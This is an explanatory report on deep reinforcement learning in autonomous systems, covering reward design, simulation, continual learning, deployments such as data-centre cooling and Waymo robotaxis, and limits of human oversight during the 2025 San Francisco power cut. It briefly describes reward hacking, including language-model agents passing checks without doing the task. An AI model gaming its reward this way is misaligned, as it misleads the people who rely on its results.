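# Societal and Governance Issues of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Systems

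## What is deep reinforcement learning, and what changes outside games?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that combines reinforcement learning with deep learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trying actions, receiving a score for the results and adjusting itself to score higher. Deep learning adds a neural network, an adjustable mathematical function large enough to take in raw data such as camera images. The combination became widely known through games. In the 2010s DeepMind used it to build a program that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, and then AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Engineers now use it to help train robotaxis, robots, industrial controllers and software agents, whose mistakes can harm people.

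### Agent, policy and reward

The *agent* is the system that observes, acts and learns; the word does not imply awareness or responsibility. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the agent receives information about the current situation, the *state*, and takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a *reward function*, a formula chosen by the designers, converts what happened into a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training is a search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

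*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, gives the example of a system that recommends videos. The state is a user's viewing history, the action is the next video, and the reward might be how long the user watches. For a self-driving car, the actions are steering and acceleration, and the reward might combine lane position with fuel use.

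Most machine learning uses labelled examples. A developer who wants a network to read medical scans collects thousands of scans, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and adjusts the network until its answers match the diagnoses. Reinforcement learning has no such labels. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle. Nobody tells the child the correct angle for the handlebars, so the child learns from staying up or falling over.

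Without an answer key, the agent learns what reward its action earned but not whether another action would have earned more, so it has to try actions whose results are unknown. This is called *exploration*, and some of the actions it tries will be bad. The agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, and therefore what data it learns from. The reward may arrive thousands of steps after the decision that earned it, which makes it hard to work out which decision deserves the credit.

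Early reinforcement learning systems stored what they had learned in a table, with an entry for every state. This works for noughts and crosses but is impractical for camera input, because a camera almost never produces the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which takes in a list of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and outputs another list, such as a score for each possible action. Training changes the network's adjustable settings, or parameters, which can number in the billions, so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The network can then respond to states that did not appear in training. However, no engineer wrote the resulting policy as a set of rules, and working out such rules from the parameters is difficult.

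### How a designer's number becomes someone else's risk

The agent's objective is a total over time, which the field calls the *return*:

G = Σ γᵗ × rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives after t steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. The formula adds up all the rewards, but shrinks each one by a factor of γ for every step before it arrives. The discount factor controls the *horizon*, which is how far into the future rewards still count for the agent. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and one fifty steps away for about 0.5%. With γ = 0.99, those figures are about 90% and 61%.

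Suppose a company trains a delivery robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The robot receives a reward of 10 on arrival and nothing on the way. The short route takes 5 steps, but its last step is a busy crossing where the robot crashes one time in ten. The safe route takes 8 steps and has no such crossing. The designers set the reward for a crash at −10.

On the short route, the average reward at the end is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which five steps of discounting reduce to 8 × 0.9⁵ = 4.72. The safe route is worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30, so a policy that maximises the return takes the short route. If the designers set the crash penalty at 20 instead of 10, the short route is worth 7 × 0.9⁵ = 4.13, and the policy takes the safe route. The two routes are worth the same at a penalty of about 17.

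The crossing and the odds of a crash have not changed. The short route leads to about a hundred crashes in a thousand trips, and the people at the crossing had no say in whether the penalty was 10 or 20. The discount factor matters just as much, although it looks like a technical detail. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 10, the short route is worth 7.61 and the safe route 9.23. The safe route would be worth more even if a crash carried no penalty beyond the lost delivery, because three extra steps now reduce the value of a delivery very little.

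This is why Gilbert and colleagues see the main risk of reinforcement learning in how designers specify the task, whereas with other machine learning they look first at the outputs. They write that specifying a reward often amounts to a decision of public policy. Another problem is that the return is an average. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that the worst case matters more for many real systems. They recommend that developers report each component of the reward separately, so that readers can see the trade-offs the policy made. For the robot, that would mean publishing the crash rate next to the delivery time.

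### Four conditions that games meet

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) was an early examination of what would follow if the method spread beyond games. Written mainly for researchers and policy practitioners in AI ethics and governance, it raises six concerns. People may be unable to oversee a system that makes hundreds of small decisions within moments. A system that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, which may be unacceptable in a hospital or on a road. A reward function may omit something important, or serve the company that wrote it at the expense of everyone else. The need for data may encourage surveillance. Attackers may tamper with these systems, or use them, for example to learn which disinformation persuades whom. More dexterous robots may take over manual jobs that earlier studies had considered hard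 to automate. Few such systems were in wide use in 2021, and the paper presents this delay as time for governance researchers to prepare.

Deep reinforcement learning works best under four conditions, which rarely hold together outside a computer. The environment should be well defined, so that designers can specify what the agent observes, what it can do and how time divides into steps. The reward should suit the task, carry enough information to learn from, and be hard to game. Collecting high reward in a way the designers did not want is called *reward hacking*. Data should be plentiful, so the agent must be able to act and get feedback quickly and easily. Developers also need a lot of computing power, partly because they usually have to train many versions before they find settings that work.

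Go meets all four. The rules define every legal move, and each game ends in a win or a loss. A program can play against itself continuously without risk to anyone, so more computing power gives it more experience. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo faced positions that had never come up in its training, and Whittlestone and colleagues note that it still played at least as well as a human expert. Those positions were new arrangements of stones, but the rules and the board were the same as in training.

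Nobody can list everything that might happen on a street. The car observes only part of the state and may miss, for example, a child behind a parked van. Driving has no score, so the designers have to assign numbers to progress, comfort and danger, and somebody may have to define good traffic flow before a car can learn good behaviour. Experience on the road accumulates only in real time. The car would learn most from crashes, but the developers cannot permit them.

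A power grid looks more promising, since engineers understand its physics and its operators measure it closely. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of simulated control tasks developed with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany. The agent has to keep a grid running for a month, making a decision every five minutes, or more than 8,000 in total. It can switch lines, reroute power inside substations or change what the generators produce. A substation with seven connected elements can be rearranged in 55 ways, and a single substation in the larger grids can have over 65,000 possible arrangements. Some lines fail without warning, and a prolonged overload can permanently damage equipment.

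The reward is also not as clear as the result of a Go game. In RL2Grid it is a weighted sum, R = αR(survive) + βR(overload) + ηR(cost), with terms for keeping the grid up, keeping lines below capacity and keeping costs down. As with the crash penalty, someone has to choose the weights α, β and η, and that choice decides how much risk of overload on a power grid a given saving justifies.

A policy that works in normal conditions can still fail when equipment breaks down. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained a policy on a small simulated grid. In normal conditions, it kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 steps. When Malik forced a power line out of service, the average run ended within 50 steps. These were small tests (30 and 20 runs) of one basic design, so the exact figures deserve little weight.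 The general risk is better established, because standard training maximises expected reward, and a high average doesn't rule out a catastrophic action in a rare situation.

Computing power is the only one of the four conditions that money can reliably buy. Much of the engineering since then has tried to use computing power to provide the other three, by building simulators.

### Training in a simulator and training in the world

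In a simulator, data is effectively unlimited and a bad action harms nobody. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that good simulators rarely exist for the systems companies would like to control. Often there is only one copy of the system, so a developer cannot run many in parallel. The system may also be slow, fragile or expensive to run. The agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning, which limits how much it can explore. In drug treatment or advertising, the reward may come months after the action.

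Developers can partly get around this problem by training a policy on logs of how people or earlier software ran the system. But well-run systems seldom break their safety limits, so the logs contain very few examples of the situations where a mistake would matter most.

The more common answer is *simulation-to-reality transfer*, in which developers train the policy in a simulator and then run it in the physical world. Success depends on how closely the simulator matches that world. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list the usual gaps. Friction and mass are hard to model exactly, real joints wear out, sensors respond with delays, and real light differs from rendered light. A popular remedy is to vary these properties at random during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that developers hope includes the real ones. Some of the gains have been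 large. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that needed 5,000 real-world samples, where an earlier approach needed 580,000.

Better simulators bring the public both benefits and risks, as Whittlestone and colleagues noted in 2021. A mistake in a simulator does almost no harm, which removes much of the danger of learning by trial and error. But a company could also train an agent in private and release it only when finished, giving the public fewer warning signs beforehand. And an agent that performs well in simulation may still fail badly outside it.

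### Frozen policies and continual learning

A *frozen policy* changes after release only through a new software version, whereas under *continual learning* the agent keeps learning from its own operation. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that picks up one type of object at one place on a production line. With a frozen policy, the arm works as long as nothing changes, but it will probably fail if the factory switches to a different object.

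They thought the first real-world systems would probably be frozen, meaning they would stop learning once deployed. But they considered frozen agents fit only for static, strictly regulated settings, so they assumed that most important future applications would need some form of continual learning. Several of their concerns depend on this assumption, because a system that keeps learning needs a constant supply of new data and can change faster than its overseers can follow.

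Behdin and colleagues, who would like to see more continual learning, concede that agents typically stop learning once they are deployed. Their examples include AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. They also describe exceptions. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to passengers and updates itself from the results. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, goes through a cycle of release, feedback and update every one and a half to two hours. Both work in settings where feedback is quick and a single bad decision does little harm, quite unlike driving on a street or running a power grid.

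Behdin and colleagues argue that the others should follow wherever a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment. They reason that equipment ages, goals and regulations change, and events occur that training didn't cover. The agent's own actions also change its surroundings. For example, each time Lyft's system assigns a driver, it moves that driver across the city. A frozen policy therefore gets worse until someone notices and retrains it.

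Continual learning raises a safety concern, since a developer can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. Their reply is only partly convincing, because retraining that waits for a person is slower but also gives that person a chance to test the new policy before it is released. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a persistent trade-off between adapting to new tasks and preserving old skills. An old skill that disappears unnoticed may be one that a safety test relied on.

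Language-model agents, which are language models that take actions with software tools, complicate the distinction. Their parameters usually stay fixed after release, partly because every update calls for a new round of safety evaluation. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, left the parameters alone and gave the agent an external memory. After each task, the agent wrote down a short rule about what had worked or failed, which it could look up later. On 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times, this raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times its baseline when the agent was told only whether it was right or wrong, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct solution after each failure.

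The three work for the company that makes the memory system, and their feedback was always accurate, which a real bank's would not be. The agent also met the same tasks again, so part of the gain comes from remembering them. Still, an inspector who confirmed that a "frozen" agent's parameters had not changed since release would be correct but would miss the change in what the agent does.

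## Where is it in use today?

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, looked for companies using deep reinforcement learning in practice and found two examples, both at Google. One reduced the power consumption of data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, built image-recognition models. Irpan worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and wanted the field to succeed, which makes the criticism more credible.

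Much of the complaint was that deep reinforcement learning needed too much data. A leading program for Atari games needed about 83 hours of play to match human scores (taking the median over 57 games), while most people pick up such a game within minutes. Older methods often did better. Engineers with an accurate model of a machine can calculate good movements from it, and Irpan noted that the famous Boston Dynamics robots worked this way, without reinforcement learning. Training was also unreliable. Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers it started from, and three of the runs failed, a rate that the field still counted as working.

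Irpan suggested that examples were scarce either because the method was not robust enough or because companies were using it without saying so, and thought the first more likely.

Examples are now much easier to find, but they range from laboratory demonstrations to products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scale to separate them, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) also uses. At level 0, a policy has run only in simulation. Levels 1 and 2 are laboratory tests, first in limited and then in varied conditions. Levels 3 and 4 are real-world tests, first in confined and then in diverse conditions, and level 5 is a commercial product. A high level does not mean the task is hard. The ratings are also partly subjective, because many papers describe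 only one real-world trial.

### Data centres and buildings

DeepMind's first cooling system for Google only made recommendations, which operators had to carry out themselves. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced a large saving, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 Google had given the software direct control at several data centres.

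*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that also satisfies safety constraints. Operators can take back control at any time. At launch, the system improved the energy efficiency of cooling by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30%, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. These figures compare the system with past performance, not with similar plants running without it, so other changes may account for part of the gain.

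It is not clear that Google's data center cooling system uses reinforcement learning. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it does. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and their description would also fit a predictive network combined with an ordinary search for the best setting. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, found no public proof that the system uses reinforcement learning. Irpan and Whittlestone et al. both list it among the method's practical successes, so a standard example of reinforcement learning may be misclassified.

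Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that sets only the amount of air that fans supply to the servers. The limits on temperature and humidity stay fixed. Meta built a physics-based simulator of the building to train the policy, because a bad action in a live data centre could overheat the equipment. Training starts from real past conditions, tries different airflows in the simulator, and fits the network to the choices that earned the most reward. The simulator can also produce conditions that have never occurred at the building, and Meta can use it to prepare a policy for a new data centre with no operating history.

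In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy reduced the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20%, and water use by 4%. By September 2024, Meta was extending the approach to its existing data centres. Meta's 20% covers only the fans, so it is not comparable with Google's 30%. The companies reported both figures themselves.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports that most data centres still use conventional controllers, which staff tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, puts the cost savings from early learned controllers in the low double digits, compared with manual settings. Cautious manual settings are fairly easy to beat, so these savings do not show that reinforcement learning beats a good conventional optimiser. Rawat records two live trials in other commercial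 buildings. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (2025), Farooq and Iqbal found plenty of research on factory scheduling, stock control and maintenance, but they list real-world deployment among the field's common problems.

### Robots and drones

Boston Dynamics, which Irpan had used as an example of success without reinforcement learning, has since adopted it. According to Tang and colleagues, the company is one of several that use reinforcement learning in controlling four-legged robots for work such as industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. The learned part controls how the robot walks, while a person or another program controls where it goes.

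Developers usually train a policy in simulation and then use it on the real robot without further training, a method called simulation-to-reality transfer. One common technique uses two policies. The first trains with information that is easy to get only in a simulator, such as the exact shape of the ground and how the feet touch it. The second learns to imitate the first using only what the robot's own sensors can detect. Researchers have also had robots learn to walk in the physical world, but most of that work has been confined to limited laboratory conditions.

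Four-legged robots are ahead partly because they are stable and fairly cheap. Two-legged robots cost more and fall more easily after a small error. Companies have shown humanoids performing advanced movements, but a 2024 survey by Tang and colleagues found no public technical reports showing whether reinforcement learning had played any part.

In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deniz, Parsons and Auat Cheein (2026) trained a policy to move a humanoid robot's left arm to a target position, as a step towards picking apples. In a simplified simulator, the arm reached about 70% of 1,000 random targets. They then ran 30 trials on the physical robot, with targets limited to a zone suited to apple picking. The hand ended up 2.6 cm from the target on average, within the 4 cm the designers allowed. The network did not change during these trials.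 This is probably level 1, because reaching for a point in space is only the first part of picking an apple.

Learned policies have made less progress in finding a route. Most commercial wheeled robots still navigate with conventional software because learned policies are harder to interpret and have weaker safety guarantees. In drone racing, a policy has matched human champions after its developers used data from real flights to correct their simulator. But learned racing policies are still less robust than human pilots, and most tests of learned flight control have taken place indoors, without obstacles.

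### Driving and Waymo's two loops

In 2024, Tang and colleagues found few real-world successes in driving. In one experiment, a car learned to follow a lane by trying to get as far as it could before the safety driver intervened. In another, researchers put a learned cruise control in 100 vehicles to smooth traffic and set fixed limits on what it could command.

The survey relied on published experiments, so it could easily miss companies' private work. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes reinforcement learning as part of the training behind a working robotaxi service. By the end of 2025, that service had covered more than 170 million miles without a human driver, according to Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026).

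Waymo's system has three main parts. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates artificial traffic, and the Critic evaluates the driving.

The inner loop takes place entirely in simulation:

1. The Simulator sets up a scene, which might be a real street with different weather or a collision about to happen.
2. The Driver chooses a path, and the Simulator works out what happens next, including how other road users respond.
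3. The Driver receives a reward or a penalty for the result, based on feedback from the Critic.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the Driver so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and the cycle repeats on a massive scale.

The most capable version of Waymo's Driver is too large to run in a car, so the company trains a smaller network to reproduce its behaviour.

The outer loop starts on the road. Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a cyclist who appears from behind a bus:

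1. The Critic goes through the driving logs and flags the event.
2. Waymo generates a better response, such as slowing down earlier, and adds it to the Driver's training data.
3. The retrained Driver faces tests in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fix worked.
4. Waymo releases the new version to the fleet once its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

A separate onboard check also examines the paths the Driver proposes. In the outer loop, the Driver receives the correction as an example of better driving, which resembles ordinary machine learning with labelled examples. The car does not experiment on the public to see which action earns the most reward.

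Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same base model. Waymo presents this as a strength, since an improvement to the base model helps all three. It could also be a weakness, because if the base model represents a rare kind of vehicle badly, the Driver may mishandle it, the Simulator may depict it wrongly and the Critic may miss the mistake.

Waymo's account leaves out the reward function and how much of the driving comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating recorded trips. An outsider who sees a robotaxi cut into a lane therefore cannot tell whether the designers set a penalty too low or the training data contained a bad example. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives even less detail about Tesla. It mentions that the company was attempting to plan its cars' behaviour with a method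 inspired by MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, but this does not show that the method reached customers' cars.

### Recommendations and language models

An online service can learn directly from its users' clicks. Examples given by Whittlestone and colleagues in 2021 included choosing notifications on Facebook and automating parts of electronic trading with LOXM, a J.P. Morgan system. Rawat lists recommendations and online marketplaces among the practical uses of deep reinforcement learning.

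It is hard to know how common reinforcement learning is in recommender systems. In 2018, Irpan had expected to find it there but believed that simpler methods still dominated. One of these, the contextual bandit, learns which suggestion gets the best immediate response, without planning ahead. A reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon may instead pick today's video for its effect on what the user watches next month. Users cannot see which method a service uses, although the difference could matter to them.

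Language models are almost certainly the use of deep reinforcement learning with the most users. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it with reinforcement learning as part of what they call post-training. The model's output is the action. The reward can come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. For a language-model agent, the actions also include running programs and searching files. Rawat lists post-training among the real-world uses of reinforcement learning, and Bista covers human feedback and reasoning models separately in a 2026 textbook on the subject.

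This setting is similar to the games that suited the method well. The agent works inside a computer, developers can run many copies at once, and a failed attempt at a coding exercise harms nobody. The reward is less reliable, because agents sometimes find ways to pass a check without doing the task.

### Do deployed systems keep learning?

A common view is that physical systems run frozen policies. The main cases compare as follows, with two online services for contrast.

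| System | What the learned part controls | Where it trains | After release | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Equipment settings | Operating data | Improved as data grew; update process not public | Several data centres by 2018 |
| Meta's cooling | Airflow | Simulator, starting from past conditions | Update process not public | Pilot from 2021, wider rollout by 2024 |
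| Four-legged robots | Walking | Mostly simulator | Usually frozen | Products (level 5) |
| Humanoid arm | Joint movements | Simulator | Frozen | Laboratory (level 1) |
| Waymo's Driver | The car's path | Simulator and road data | New versions after testing | Robotaxi fleet |
| Lyft's matching | Which driver gets which passenger | Live operation | Keeps learning | In service since 2021 |
| Cursor Tab | Code suggestions | Users' responses | New version every two hours or less | Product |

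The view holds up well for walking robots. It probably holds for Waymo too, since Waymo describes improvements made through tested releases and never mentions a car that changes its own policy. It is less certain for cooling, because Google's system improved as its data grew, which suggests that its networks were retrained repeatedly. Gamble and Gao quote an operator who saw this improvement as the main attraction: "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." They do not explain how often any retraining happened or whether anyone approved each new version.

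Freezing a policy also provides less stability than it seems to. Each Waymo car may run a fixed policy, but the fleet as a whole learns from its own driving, and each release is the last step of that learning. Tsui lists faster learning from the latest driving data as one of the main challenges for Waymo's engineers. As the time between releases shrinks, the fleet becomes more like one that learns continually. The important remaining difference is that each release is tested first, and a shorter cycle leaves less time for testing.

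### The 2021 forecast

Whittlestone and colleagues expected the first systems to stop learning once deployed, and they were largely right. They also suggested that better simulators could make reinforcement learning much more feasible for driving, which is consistent with Waymo's account.

Their assumption that most important applications would need continual learning has held up less well. They thought frozen agents were limited to static settings, but robotaxis drive on changing city streets with what appear to be frozen policies. This seems to be possible because training in varied simulations produces policies that can handle a wide range of situations, and regular releases deal with much of the remaining change. Using frozen policies reduces the 2021 concern about data collection less than one might expect, because Waymo's outer loop depends on a steady supply of recordings from the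 road even though the cars do not learn as they drive.

The paper also covers city infrastructure at length, such as power, traffic and water. Progress there looks slower, and Marchesini's and Malik's power-grid studies both ran in simulation.

The largest omission in Whittlestone and colleagues' paper was the language model. They mentioned general-purpose personal assistants as a possible result of progress, but expected them to come from agents that had become better at transferring skills between tasks. Irpan's 2018 essay came closer. Its list of plausible futures included learning reward functions from human ratings and using reinforcement learning to fine-tune a system trained in another way, and developers of language models now do both.

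### What remains of the sceptics' case

Irpan's technical objections to deep reinforcement learning have held up better than the conclusion that it was still a research topic. Ter and colleagues report that most algorithms still need millions of interactions, and that policies often fail when real conditions differ from those in training. Rawat describes the method as brittle and sensitive to small set-up choices.

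Rawat also ran a test that illustrates the long-standing complaint that deep reinforcement learning needs too much data. Each method had 500 steps to learn to manage stock in a simulated supply chain with a retailer and a supplier. A standard deep reinforcement learning program ended with costs of about 211 per step, compared with 106 for ordering the average of past demand, about 10 for a simple stock rule at each stage, and 6.6 for the best possible policy. The test is harsh, since 500 steps is very little experience for this type of program, but a business that places one order a day would need well over a year to collect that much.

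Another program in the same test learned a model of the supply chain and used it to plan, and its costs fell to 8. Rawat had given it the general form of a good policy, so it had much less to learn. The successful physical systems get similar help. Meta's policy sets only the airflow, and the policies in four-legged robots control only the walking. In both cases, engineers built a simulator to supply the experience and left the rest of the job to conventional software. Irpan's essay had listed both plentiful experience and a simplified problem among the conditions that make success more likely.

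## Can people oversee a system that acts faster than they can check?

When Google gave its cooling software direct control, its operators stopped handling each change themselves and kept oversight only through their power to step in.

### Four forms of oversight

People can oversee an automated system in four main ways:

- **Approving each decision.** The system proposes an action and waits until a person agrees.
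- **Watching and stepping in.** The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can interrupt.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** A person goes through records of what the system did and corrects what went wrong.
- **Setting limits in advance.** Designers or regulators decide what the system may do, and what happens when it reaches a limit, before it starts work.

Having a person approve decisions is the most familiar form of oversight. Whittlestone and colleagues observed in 2021 that most AI systems supported decisions that doctors, stockbrokers or lawyers were already making, so it was easy to keep those people in charge. But a system that manages a building's energy use makes so many small adjustments that nobody could practically check them all, even afterwards, and it may be too complex for anyone to spot a mistake as it happens. Continual learning would make both problems worse.

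The argument combines several problems that don't always occur together. The simulated power-grid agents in RL2Grid act slowly enough for an engineer to approve each decision, but they choose from so many possible arrangements that the engineer would have little basis for rejecting the proposed one. Slowing a system down therefore gives people time to approve its decisions, but doesn't ensure that they can judge them.

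Whittlestone and colleagues also predicted economic pressure to let systems make more decisions themselves rather than wait for slow human input. Google's cooling system fits that prediction. Robotaxis do too, because a company that removes the driver saves little if it has to pay someone to watch each car.

### What remote assistants do

Robotaxi companies rely on *remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance respond to a car's requests for guidance without driving it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once.

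The assistants answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of staff, and whoever answers it then returns to the pool. A request might be about whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty or which way to go around an obstacle. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo (2026) said that staff answer in seconds on average, that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies, and that the software can reject staff advice.

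Approval on request needs far fewer people than approving everything, but it relies on the software to identify when a person is needed. If a car misreads a scene and its software detects no uncertainty, it sends no request, and nobody can correct the mistake in time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases, the car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

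Waymo (2026) later gave an account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency prepared with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals fail. Waymo sees no notable problems for several hours. |
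| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline. |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
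| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a Waymo car blocking a fire crew's route. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about autonomous vehicles. |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is the number of stops. The Voice of San Francisco pointed out that some cars stopped more than once, and Waymo says the total includes stops in ordinary traffic.

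After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars.

Waymo's hotline for emergency workers was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport. The city considers these figures an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency.

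### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo attributes the failure to a backlog of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Since the power cut, it has started notifying its cars of regional outages so that they send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Waymo's managers apologised to the city for poor communication, but the company told the state regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the agency's current rulemaking.

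At first, several outside experts suspected that a phone network failure had cut the cars off from their assistants. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests that companies may sort and assign requests badly, which can cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in order of arrival might advise a car that had no room to move.

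Waymo and its critics largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the company should have anticipated it. The critics have the better case. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that California loses power all the time. Waymo also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency. According to the SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

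### Why enough staff suddenly became too few

A company can look well staffed and still fail. Suppose 2,000 cars share 25 assistants, each car sends a request once every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The resulting 1,000 requests an hour keep about 17 assistants busy.

Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every ten minutes of driving. At first, 12,000 requests arrive an hour, but 25 people, taking one minute for each, can answer only 1,500. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, 1,500 cars an hour get an answer and drive for ten minutes, so only 250 are moving at any one time (1,500 × 10/60). The other 1,750 are standing still, and a typical car waits more than an hour for an answer.

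The company would need 200 assistants to keep up with 12,000 requests an hour, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Its engineers could instead let the cars resolve nine out of ten requests without help, leaving 1,200 an hour, which the existing staff could handle.

The second option is much cheaper, and Waymo's changes move toward it. They address overloaded oversight by reducing how much people oversee. This may well be right if the cars handle dark signals as reliably as Waymo says and the confirmations rarely changed anything. But Waymo declined to tell Markey how often an assistant's input alters a car's plan, so outsiders can't judge what the confirmations contributed.

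Staffing based on average demand works when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because they usually need it at different times. But a power cut, an earthquake or a faulty software update affects many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes another shared failure. Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, and having more assistants would not have recharged them.

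### What the Markey inquiry found

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from his office, reports that all seven refused to say how often their staff intervene. An outsider would need that number, among others, to repeat the staffing calculation for a real fleet.

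Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the software resolves most of them without help. Waymo could address the second objection by publishing both the number of requests and the share that staff answered.

Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort, but Aurora, May Mobility, Waymo and Zoox say they do not use remote driving. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company in the inquiry uses assistants abroad.

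Markey's office also worries about signal delay, which is typically 150 milliseconds each way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A tenth of a second probably matters little when the car brakes and steers itself. The harmful delays in San Francisco came from the queue and lasted minutes.

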